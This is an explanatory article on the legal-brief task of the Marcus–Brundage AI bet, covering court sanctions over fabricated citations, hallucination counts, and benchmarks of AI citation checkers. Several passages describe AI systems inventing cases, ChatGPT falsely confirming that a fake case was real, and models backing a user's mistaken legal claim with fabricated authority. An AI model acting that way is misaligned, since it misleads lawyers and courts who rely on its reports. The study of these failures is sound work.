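# Legal briefs without invented cases: a task in the Marcus–Brundage bet on AI by the end of 2027

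## What does the bet ask of AI, and where did the legal brief task come from?

The Marcus–Brundage bet is a public wager on how capable artificial intelligence will be at the end of 2027. Gary Marcus, a scientist who has written several books on the mind and on AI, is a well-known sceptic of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who spent six years at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and left in October 2024. On 30 December 2024 they agreed on a list of ten tasks and bet on whether AI could do at least eight of them. The full text of the fifth task is "Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without hallucinating any cases."

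A legal brief is a written argument that one side files to persuade a court to rule in its favor. Briefs rely heavily on past decisions because courts in the United States and other common-law countries generally follow earlier rulings on the same point of law. A brief identifies each decision with a citation, which usually gives the case's name, the volume and page where the decision is printed, the court and the year. For instance, *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), begins on page 483 of volume 347 of the US Supreme Court's official reports. The judge and the other side can use the citation to check that the decision exists.

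Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to predict text, and they can produce a legal citation whether or not the decision exists. False content that an AI system presents as fact is called a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the models to students who guess at a hard exam question instead of admitting they are unsure. In a brief, the result may be an invented case, meaning a cited decision that does not exist, or a misdescribed case, meaning a real decision that the brief misquotes or cites for something the court never said.

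### The terms

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage staked unequal sums. If AI can do eight or more of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can do fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both men also pledged to donate their own sums whoever wins, so the result decides who picks the charities. At those odds, someone taking Brundage's side only for the money would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even. The two men attribute the odds to Brundage's strong confidence and warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

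The other nine tasks are to follow and summarise an unseen film; do much the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality; learn almost any new video game within hours; produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description; write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; and turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Both men agree that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work.

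Brundage wins if AI fails at no more than two of the tasks. Three of them require prize-winning work, so AI must complete at least one of those three even if it manages everything else. If it fails at briefs, it must complete at least two of the three.

A panel of judges acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage will decide the bet. The judges have broad discretion and may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They will assess whether each task is technically feasible by the end of 2027 at modest cost, for which the text suggests $1 million of computing plus ten person-weeks of effort per task. This means nobody needs to have won a lawsuit with an AI-written brief. Marcus and Brundage wanted to avoid counting a task as failed merely because no one had bothered to build a system for it. That clause probably matters less for briefs, which have an obvious market, than for screenplays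 or obituaries.

### From a dare to Elon Musk to the fifth task

The wording of the task is older than the bet. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed, in a live discussion on his social network X, that AI "smarter than any one human" would arrive around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against the prediction, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. Marcus then answered Musk in an open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk did not accept the bet. He had also ignored a smaller offer two years earlier, made by Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.

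A few days after Musk's remark, Marcus published a follow-up essay, *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*. He pointed out that to win such a bet he would need only one piece of intellectual work that the best humans can do and AI cannot. His list of candidates included eleven things that "ordinary people do" and that he seriously doubted AI would manage by the end of 2025. Most were physical, such as driving off-road, cleaning unfamiliar houses or looking after children. Legal briefs came last, in exactly the words that the bet later used, even though ordinary people usually leave briefs to lawyers.

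News reports probably influenced the choice of this task. By his own account, Marcus had been giving examples of lawyers who got into trouble by relying on ChatGPT since about June 2023, the month a New York judge fined two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over invented cases.

When Marcus and Brundage wrote their list in December, they left out physical tasks, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They also sorted the ten tasks by difficulty: four that one might expect of ordinary adults, two that need the ability of human experts, and four at the limits of the most proficient people. They did not say which tasks belong in which group, but the list seems to run in that order, which would make briefs and code the two expert tasks. That reading makes better sense of the brief task than the essay did, and it sets a higher standard, because the natural comparison becomes a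 competent lawyer.

### Why Marcus expects failure and Brundage expects success

Marcus made his fullest case on hallucination in May 2025, a few months after the bet. *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* examines a short AI-written biography of the actor Harry Shearer that called him British, though he is American, and got the name of his best-known film character wrong. Marcus argues that a language model learns which words tend to occur near each other. Entertainers' names often occur near the words "British actor", so the model produces that phrase whether or not it is true. On this account, invented cases have the same cause. The model has learned the format of a reference, but it fills in the details with whatever fits and never checks the result against lists that anyone can find online. Marcus added that o3, then a recent OpenAI model, hallucinated more than some of its predecessors,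 which suggested to him that the problem was not fading as models improved.

This argument is about a type of system, not AI in general. The day after the bet, Marcus wrote in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that AI would presumably solve its problems with factuality and reasoning "someday", though current techniques had so far fallen short.

About ten days before the bet, on the day OpenAI announced o3, Brundage wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI would almost certainly outdo people in nearly every cognitive domain within a few years. Models first learn by imitating text from the internet, and developers then improve them through feedback and trial and error. Brundage thought that with enough of this further training, an AI system could beat humans at any well-defined task. He expected developers to scale up that method, build much larger data centres and increasingly use AI for AI research.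 He wrote that society had barely begun to prepare for "superhuman legal reasoning". He also admitted that he had no airtight argument.

The two arguments barely overlap. Marcus writes about reliability and Brundage about how capable AI will become. The brief task requires both, because AI needs the ability to write a "cogent, persuasive" brief and the reliability to do so "without hallucinating any cases." Brundage's essay doesn't discuss false citations, but his reasoning extends to them fairly easily. Whether a cited case exists is about as well-defined as legal questions get, so it seems like something AI could get better at through trial and error.

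Marcus has since returned to the subject, but Brundage apparently has not. In *AI literacy, hallucinations, and the law*, also from May 2025, Marcus wrote that lawyers filing invented cases were "a routine occurrence" and that the cases that became public were probably a small fraction of the total. He may well be right, but this is weak evidence about the bet. It shows what happens when busy people paste in the output of whatever chatbot they have to hand, whereas the judges must ask what a good system could do with a reasonable budget.

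At the end of that year, Marcus reported in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the ten tasks, "or maybe any", and predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Taylor, an outside reviewer, agreed in *2025 in AI predictions* that the count was no higher than four and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task. Neither assessed the legal brief task separately. Brundage still held his general view, writing in early 2026 in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that AI progress was "not even close to hitting any walls".

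### What would count as doing it

The task is only nine words long and comes from a list written to needle Elon Musk, so it is imprecise as a test. It does not specify a court, a country, a length or a kind of brief, and a routine motion to postpone a hearing is much easier to write than an appeal on a contested point of constitutional law. The judges will have to decide these details, with some help from the rest of the bet.

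The word "any" sets the standard at zero invented cases. It looks deliberate, since the obituary task forbids only "obvious" hallucinations. But the task doesn't say how many briefs must meet that standard. The code and novel tasks include the word "reliably" and this one does not, so on the most literal reading a single clean brief would be enough. Marcus can't have meant that, because chatbots could already produce an occasional clean brief by luck. The mathematics task offers a better model, because a note to the bet proposes testing it on twenty papers and defines success as twenty out of twenty.

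Twenty briefs would be a rather lenient test. A system that invented a case in one brief in a hundred would still produce twenty clean briefs in a row about 82% of the time, and 200 in a row about 13% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a hundred, the judges would need to see roughly 300 briefs in a row without an invented case. Whether they should require that many depends on whether they read "any" as describing the briefs in front of them or as a claim about the system.

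"Hallucinating a case" is harder to define, and legal writers have not settled the vocabulary. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), courts tend to separate plain fakes, which include fake quotations from real cases, from trickier misstatements of what real cases decided. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, sorts the errors by what it takes to catch them. A database search can expose a citation to a case that does not exist, or one whose name does not match its number. To catch a misquotation or a misrepresented holding, a person or a program has to read the opinion.

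The narrow reading, on which only invented cases count, fits the wording better. To hallucinate a case ordinarily means to make one up, and Marcus himself writes of "faked cases" and of ChatGPT making cases up. Misdescribed cases would still count against a brief, but under the softer standard of cogency, which a brief fails if it rests its main point on a decision that went the other way. Lawyers stretch precedents often enough that a rule of zero misdescriptions would hold AI to a higher standard than the profession meets. Fabricated quotations from real decisions fall between the two, and the bet's judges could reasonably decide either way.

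The tasks on books, screenplays and scientific discoveries all begin "With little or no human involvement". Marcus's 2024 essay had no such phrase, and he and Brundage added it to those three tasks but not to the brief task. So some human help with the brief seems to be allowed, and in practice a lawyer would have to supply the facts of the dispute and the result the client wants. But there must be a limit, because a lawyer could easily write the whole brief in ten person-weeks, and a person who deletes invented cases from the draft is doing what the task is meant to test. The sensible rule is probably that people may instruct the system but may not fix its citations.

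A general model with access to a legal database and a citation checker should qualify under the bet's terms, much as a lawyer may use a law library. The database allows retrieval, which gives the model documents found by a search so that it need not answer from memory. The checker compares each citation in a draft with a database of real decisions. The bet allows some tailoring, but it rules out ten completely separate systems and a "completely bespoke" system for one task, so a product that could only draft briefs would be more doubtful. Marcus objects that language models lack a database of records, which he says would be "a strong basis to solve the problem", and that they may never manage basic fact-checking "on their own". Given that objection, it would be strange to count the addition of a database against a system.

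### Forecasts

On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 54 forecasters answering *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%. These odds are for the whole bet, including the tasks involving Pulitzers and Nobels.

*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025), dated 30 December 2025, includes a separate forecast for the brief task. It gives an 85% chance that AI will be able to do the task by the end of 2027, using the bet's exact words. Richard Ren and Adam Khoja expect very fast progress generally, so their estimate is not neutral. They also attached no conditions to this question, although they gave detailed ones for many of the questions around it, so it is unclear which version of the task the 85% refers to. They may have meant one in which AI can look up sources, since they allow this in their forecast on hallucination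 in general. That forecast gives an 85% chance that hallucination will be more or less fixed by the end of 2028, and it counts systems that look up and cite sources because Ren and Khoja expect people to use AI that way.

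## What has happened when invented cases reached the courts?

*Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case about AI and false citations, began as a small injury claim in February 2022, when Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his left knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca moved the case to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it as too late, because the treaty that governs injuries on international flights allows only two years to sue. Mata's lawyers answered that a bankruptcy had paused that time limit. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what they did to support that argument.

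### The ChatGPT research in *Mata v. Avianca*

Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practised in state courts for about 30 years. His firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had heard about from the press and his family and assumed was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and it produced general statements of law without cases. He then asked for supporting cases, for specific holdings and for more cases. As Castel put it, "the chatbot complied by making them up." In the research prompts that appear in the order, Schwartz asked only for support for one conclusion, never whether it was right.

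Schwartz was not admitted to that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting document and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases. ChatGPT had invented six of the decisions it cited. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was supposedly a 2019 appeals court ruling by three real judges. It starts as a claim over one man's death, becomes a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and cites several decisions that do not exist. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

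Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they could find did not support Mata's argument. The court could not find the missing cases either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He got an extra week by falsely saying that he was on vacation. On 25 April he filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz had already tried and failed to find the full text of *Varghese*, but did not tell the court. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and got the answer that it was and that the main legal databases had it. The lawyers first admitted the truth on 25 May.

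Castel saw "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool". But federal Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before they sign a court paper. Because Castel had raised the issue without a request from Avianca, he could impose a sanction (a penalty for misconduct in a case) only if the lawyers had acted in bad faith, and sloppy research alone would not have been enough. He found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing without any inquiry and by lying about the vacation. He found that Schwartz had deliberately avoided confirming what he had strong reason to suspect, and had then given misleading accounts of his research.

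Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He did not order them to apologise, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology". He also wrote that things would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth in March or April, so the sanction was mostly for what the lawyers did after ChatGPT invented the cases.

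### Bigger firms, better tools and repeat offenders

*Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in the Central District of California (2025), shows that the problem extends beyond small firms using a new chatbot they don't understand, as in *Mata*. A partner at Ellis George prepared an outline using Google's Gemini and two research products made for lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. He sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, a large international firm, without mentioning AI. They used it in a ten-page brief, and nobody at either firm checked the research. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

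Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge who was handling the dispute for the court, could not verify two of the citations and emailed the lawyers. They fixed those two and filed a new version the same day, but it still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. Wilner threw out the briefs, refused the client's requests about the disputed documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He accepted the individual lawyers' apologies and did not penalize them. In his order for the Central District of California, he admitted that he "was persuaded (or at least intrigued) by the authorities" until he looked them up, and that he had almost put them in an order of his own. He added that the false citations "weren't too far off the mark" on the substance of the law. A brief can apparently persuade an experienced judge and get the law roughly right while still failing the bet's requirement of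 no invented cases.

In *Lacey*, the partner named three tools in his sworn statement but didn't say which of them produced which citation. He wasn't sure whether a tool had made the errors or he had made them himself while copying out his notes. The case therefore doesn't prove that specialist legal tools also invent cases.

Courts can impose much heavier sanctions than the one in *Mata*. A federal judge in New York ended a case by ruling against the side that had filed false citations, and in October 2026 ordered its lawyer to pay nearly $39,000. A direct warning does not always stop a lawyer from citing invented cases again, though it is hard to treat that as a finding about AI. Scientific American describes a lawyer whom the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned in April 2026. When he learned that he had cited a made-up precedent, he promised that it would not happen again, then cited more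 nonexistent cases at the end of his next sentence.

In a recent British case, *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), the invented ruling appeared in a prosecutor's record of a decision, not in a brief. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, decided to keep prosecuting a boy over something he had allegedly done when he was 11. Her written record referred three times to a 2024 ruling, *R v J*. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers received the record only in October, and found that *R v J* does not exist.

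The prosecutor then said that she had meant an older decision, *R v JTB*. The boy's lawyers replied that the older case did not contain her legal propositions either. The High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the result (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). The result depended on whether the principles she had applied were wrong in law, and the judges had already rejected the boy's criticisms of them. They did not say how the citation had got into the record, and they announced no penalty.

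The judgment does not mention AI either. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) summarises reporting by the *Guardian* that the prosecutor apparently took the case from an AI summary that appeared during an internet search. If so, invented cases can now reach people who never set out to use a chatbot. The episode gives little evidence of how well a capable system would write a brief if asked.

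### Charlotin's count

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025, after noticing while teaching that there was little data on the problem. His *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It covers false quotations and misdescribed cases as well as invented ones, and includes some decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged. At least three entries involving false citations, from Western Australia, Manchester and Maine, are slightly older than *Mata*. In all three, the person responsible was a litigant acting without a lawyer.

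By 23 November 2026 the total had reached 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The figures for 2026 have fallen each quarter:

| Period in 2026 | Cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April–June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July–September | 376 | 4.1 |
| 1 October–23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

In June 2026, however, researchers at Princeton wrote that such filings were still growing. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. Charlotin was finding two or three cases a month when he started and about five a day by May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Anyone writing in June could see that rise but not the third quarter. The second quarter wasn't over either, and the fall from the first quarter to the second was only 6%. Most likely, the numbers rose steeply until early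 2026 and have declined since.

By a rough estimate, decisions that Charlotin has yet to find could account for much of the decline, but probably not all of it. His page listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, and the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, courts had by then issued about 1,630 of the decisions in the November total, so he must have added around 175 of them later. A similar number may be missing now, mostly from recent months, so the 117 is almost certainly too low. But for the period from July to 23 November to match the first quarter's pace, he would need about 255 more cases than he had.

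Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. He told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Charlotin also offers an automated citation checker called PelAIkan, which he developed from the database. Having a checker to promote gives him a reason to say that tools are solving the problem, but little reason to play the problem down.

The decline is more impressive because AI use has been growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates, who are mostly law students, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If lawyers and litigants in general are using AI more while courts report fewer errors, errors per AI-assisted filing have probably fallen faster than the table suggests. But lawyers may also be checking citations more carefully after three years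 of embarrassing headlines. The decline would help Brundage's side of the bet if it came from better models or automatic checkers, but not if it came from lawyers looking up every case by hand, and the totals don't distinguish between these causes.

### Are misdescribed cases replacing invented ones?

Another possibility is that the errors have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which observed in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. Robert links to a November *Texas Lawyer* article that also raises the possibility that subtler errors are replacing fake citations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), a personal blog post, describes a Delaware lawyer who took the quotation marks off fabricated quotations but left the false legal claims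 in the brief.

Misdescribed cases are not new, however. Castel found that nearly all the real decisions in the *Mata* filing failed to support the points they were cited for, and most of the bad citations in *Lacey* were to cases that exist. The proportion of misdescribed to invented cases may have changed, but the only evidence here is an appeals court's impression and a few examples. Showing a trend would require sorting the database's entries by type of error and comparing them over time.

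The shift from invented to misdescribed cases would also affect how to read the table. Charlotin counts both kinds of error, so his totals would stay the same if one simply replaced the other. They would fall only if courts missed more of the new errors, which is quite likely because a quick database search does not expose a misdescribed case. Even a judge who reads the decision and spots the problem may blame an overeager lawyer instead of AI. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from errors that nobody has noticed or traced to AI. The shift would still count as progress, however, if only invented cases break the bet's rule.

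### What the counts can show about AI's ability

The totals show that AI systems have invented cases in real legal work, repeatedly and in many countries. They are much less useful for estimating how often this happens, because nobody knows how many briefs people write with AI's help. The 376 cases of the third quarter would amount to about one filing in 270 if AI had helped with 100,000 filings, and about one in 27,000 if it had helped with ten million. The first rate would be very bad for a profession that relies on citations, while the second might be lower than the error rate of tired humans.

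Courts also miss errors, or deal with them without leaving a public record. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October. Lee told the *Guardian* that the true number could be much higher, since the lower courts leave many of their rulings unpublished. Errors are even less likely to come to light when a case settles or the other side's lawyer doesn't check.

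The cases in the database are also not a fair sample of what AI can do. Most involve self-represented litigants, as Hicks notes. They often cannot afford a lawyer or a professional research service, and many presumably use free chatbots with no legal database attached. A case also enters the database only if the AI system makes an error and someone files its output without checking. The database therefore leaves out errors that careful lawyers catch, while a careless lawyer might eventually appear in it even with an excellent model.

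The records also lag by months, which is a long delay for a bet about what AI can do at the end of 2027. Castel's order came almost four months after the filing, and the British judgment came six months after the prosecutor wrote *R v J* into her record. A decision from the autumn of 2026 may concern a model from that spring, or an older one that somebody was still using for free.

An invented case would bear directly on the bet if it came from a strong current system with access to a legal database and a citation checker. Court records seldom contain enough detail to identify such a case. *Mata* is unusual because the lawyer handed over his prompts. In *Lacey*, the lawyer could not say which tool was at fault. The judges in the British case did not mention AI, and the three older entries in Charlotin's database omit the tool's name.

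## Why do AI systems invent cases, and how often do they still do it?

As Marcus argues, a language model can learn the format of a citation without learning the details. The numbers are the hardest to get right, because a model can't infer from anything else about *Brown v. Board of Education* that the opinion begins on page 483. A model working from memory either learned that number in training or is guessing.

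Kalai and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. They start with a simpler task, sorting statements into true and false. A language model can do this if we count a statement as true when the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods, because its error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, less some corrections that are usually small. No model can reliably sort statements about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, unless those facts appeared in training. The share of facts that appeared exactly once is a good guide to how much the model has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

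The page number in a case citation, like a person's birthday, can't be inferred from a pattern, so a model has to learn it from documents that mention it. Many documents cite *Brown*, but a routine trial court ruling may appear in only one or none. Models should therefore do worst on obscure law, and early tests suggest that they do. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), models made the fewest errors about US Supreme Court cases and the most about federal trial court cases. In another study, 2024 models answered the same legal scenarios set in different cities, and their hallucination rates were 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

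The theorem applies to a model before developers refine it, and it does not make invented cases inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid hallucination entirely by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

### Why models guess

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of a citation would therefore average a tenth of a point by guessing and zero by admitting doubt. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is, say, more than 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a wrong answer. A guess made with 10% confidence would then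 lose eight points on average. They show that the incentive exists, but not how much of the problem it causes.

The way lawyers ask questions can also contribute. According to LLRX, models tend to support a user's mistaken legal claim with fabricated or misdescribed cases instead of correcting it. Schwartz's requests in *Mata* sought only support for one conclusion, which invited this kind of answer.

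In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) told three small open models not to guess. Among the answers that scored poorly, the share that named a specific citation fell from 100% to 63% for one model and from 90% to 70% for another, but barely changed for the third. None of them got better at finding the right cases, since telling a model not to guess doesn't give it citations it never learned.

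The main experiment in *LegalCiteBench* tested 21 models without search. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 real court opinions, wrote legal questions based on them and asked the models for the cases each court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. This shows very poor recall, but it doesn't mean that 93% of the citations were invented, because the scoring treats a real and relevant case as wrong if the court did not cite it, and there are often many suitable precedents. The researchers also capped most answers at 400 tokens (words or fragments of words), which leaves little room when a court has cited dozens of cases.

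### Five kinds of false citation

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts false citations into five types. The examples below come from real filings, except the one with a wrong page number, which the researchers created.

| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | A self-represented litigant in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no real case | A database search |
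| Mismatched name | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | A database search |
| Wrong page | A citation points to page 511 of a decision instead of page 514 | A copy with the original page numbers |
| Misquotation | A litigant in Colorado quoted words from *Chambers v. NASCO* that are not in the decision | The text of the decision |
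| Misrepresented content | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about defamation claims that the decision does not contain | A careful reading of the decision |

A nonexistent citation is an invented case in the bet's sense, and the last two types are misdescribed cases. Mismatched names are harder to classify, because they may combine two real cases or attach an invented name to a real number. Human lawyers also make such mistakes. Liu and colleagues found a brief filed before 2022 that cited volume 216 of a series instead of volume 276. The bet's judges would therefore have reason not to count every mismatch as a hallucinated case.

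### How retrieval and citation checkers work

Retrieval is meant to prevent invented cases by using the lawyer's question to search real decisions before the model writes. But the search may miss the leading case, or return one that a later court has overruled. The model may misread what it receives, or add a citation from memory. Kalai and colleagues note that if the search finds nothing useful, training that grades answers as right or wrong still rewards guessing.

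A citation checker works on the finished draft. The simplest kind only matches the names and numbers in citations. A more thorough one also opens the cited decision, searches it for the quoted words and uses a language model to check whether the decision supports the brief's claim.

The checker needs a good database. CourtListener, a free collection run by a nonprofit, had no match for 2,854 (about 10%) of the 27,949 citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from old federal appeal briefs. Nearly all of those citations were presumably real, since many used numbering from the commercial services Westlaw and Lexis. Treating every missing case as fake would therefore raise many false alarms, while accepting missing cases would let invented ones through.

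Asking a model to check citations from memory is not much use, as Schwartz found when ChatGPT wrongly confirmed that *Varghese* was real. One task in *LegalCiteBench* was to spot and correct citation errors without searching. Most models scored between 40 and 50 out of 100, but a model that called every citation wrong and never supplied a valid correction would have scored 40.

### Early tests of chatbots and legal research tools

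The highest published rates come from *Large Legal Fictions*, a 2024 study in which Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked chatbots from 2023 more than 800,000 questions about real cases. LLRX reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of them, GPT-3.5 on 69% and Llama 2 on 88%. The questions included what a given case had decided, so these rates measure wrong answers about the law rather than invented cases in briefs.

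Companies that sell legal research tools said retrieval would stop AI systems from inventing cases. LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in 2023 and promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought that year, said its CoCounsel assistant did not make up facts.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such claims in May 2024 for *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). According to LLRX, the hallucination rate was 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 43% for GPT-4. Retrieval evidently helped, but much less than the advertising implied. These rates also include real cases that a tool misdescribed or misapplied, so a tool could have a rate of 17% without inventing any cases.

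LexisNexis had made a narrower promise than its slogan suggested. A company executive explained in spring 2024 that it was promising "not perfection" but linked citations that were all free of hallucination. A link to a document in the company's database shows that the document exists, but not that it supports the point it is cited for. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, also responded to the Stanford study, and Price (2024) added its statement to the summary of the results in *New Findings* on 24 May.

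LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* reports that the vendors objected but could not dispute that their tools sometimes hallucinated. LexisNexis has since changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of the executive's post. A lawyer had already cited the original claim to defend a filing and was fined $3,500.

The same article argues that the Stanford results are now badly out of date and that both legal tools and general models have become much better. That is very likely true, but the later evidence is thin. *Fact or Fiction?* (Ma 2025), a Princeton thesis, examined real answers from Westlaw's tool and found that it had improved but still hallucinated repeatedly. In a randomised trial from late 2024, summarised by LLRX, 127 law students did legal tasks with different tools. Those using Vincent AI, a product with retrieval, produced about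 as many hallucinations as students working without AI. Those using o1-preview, an OpenAI model without retrieval, produced more. For the bet, the Vincent AI result is more encouraging than a 17% hallucination rate.

### Eight ChatGPT models and 92 drafting requests

The test closest to the bet's task is the drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues. They took court filings that contained AI errors, worked out what request might have produced each one, and gave the 92 requests to eight ChatGPT models. One request was for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a woman pay court fees, and it included the facts of her finances. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked against CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match the citation number. They did not count misquoted or misrepresented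 cases.

About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The rise is statistically significant, but its cause is unclear. Newer models cite more cases per document, and obscure cases are harder to get right. Obscurity alone can't easily explain the rise, though, because a GPT-4o model cited the least well-known cases.

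It also matters a great deal whether the models could search the web, and most likely they were working from memory. The description of the experiment mentions no search tool. An earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, labels the models with dated names such as "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13". Liu and colleagues probably took those names from OpenAI's service for software developers, where a model does not search the web unless the developer turns that on. People using the ChatGPT website may get better results, since it can search.

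All eight were also the default models for free users at release, as Princeton CITP stresses in its summary. So the 6.57% figure is best read as the error rate of a free model from late 2025, probably without search. It is fair evidence of what a self-represented litigant might have filed at the time, but only weakly indicates how a well-equipped system would perform in late 2026.

### How well checkers catch false citations

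Liu and colleagues also tested AI systems as citation checkers. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors of all five types in half of them. They added 300 AI-written summaries, most of them wrong, of what real cases decided, and kept 390 of the 1,300 items for the final test. Each system could search CourtListener and the web for up to 30 steps per item.

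A checker can fail by missing errors or by raising false alarms, so the researchers used two measures. Recall is the share of the planted errors that the checker finds. Precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is pulled toward the lower of recall and precision, so a checker can't do well by flagging everything. With GPT-5, the researchers' system had a recall of 84.4% but a precision of only 40.8%, meaning about six in ten of its warnings were false. Its F1 score was 55.0%. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, was more selective, with a recall of 62.8%, a precision of 76.1% and an F1 score of 68.8%.

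Those totals cover all five types of error, but the bet is mainly about one of them, nonexistent citations. GPT-5 caught all of these and Opus 4.8 caught 93.5%. GPT-5 also caught every mismatched name, while Opus 4.8 caught 83.8%. Both did worst on wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the original pagination.

The results for nonexistent citations are probably too favorable. The researchers made sure the planted citations were false by using series of law reports that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". Citations invented by AI systems tend to be more plausible. *Varghese*, for instance, had a volume and page number in the Federal Reporter, a real series. The sample was also small. The published percentages fit a total of 31 nonexistent citations, and a checker that misses 9% of them on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of catching all 31.

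False alarms matter less for the rule against invented cases, but they can weaken a brief if the system deletes good precedents. The test included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener search did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Opus 4.8 flagged about 11%. The better systems searched other sources first. For example, GPT-5 confirmed an unpublished South Carolina ruling by finding another court's document that cited it.

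### The chance of a clean brief

Even a low error rate per citation can leave many briefs with at least one false citation. If each citation is false with probability p, independently of the others, a brief with n citations has no false ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A checker that catches a share r of the false citations lowers p to p(1 − r). The table uses the two ChatGPT rates and Opus 4.8's 93.5% recall for nonexistent citations. Thirty citations is close to the 27 in the *Lacey* brief. The federal appeal briefs that Liu and colleagues collected averaged about 87.

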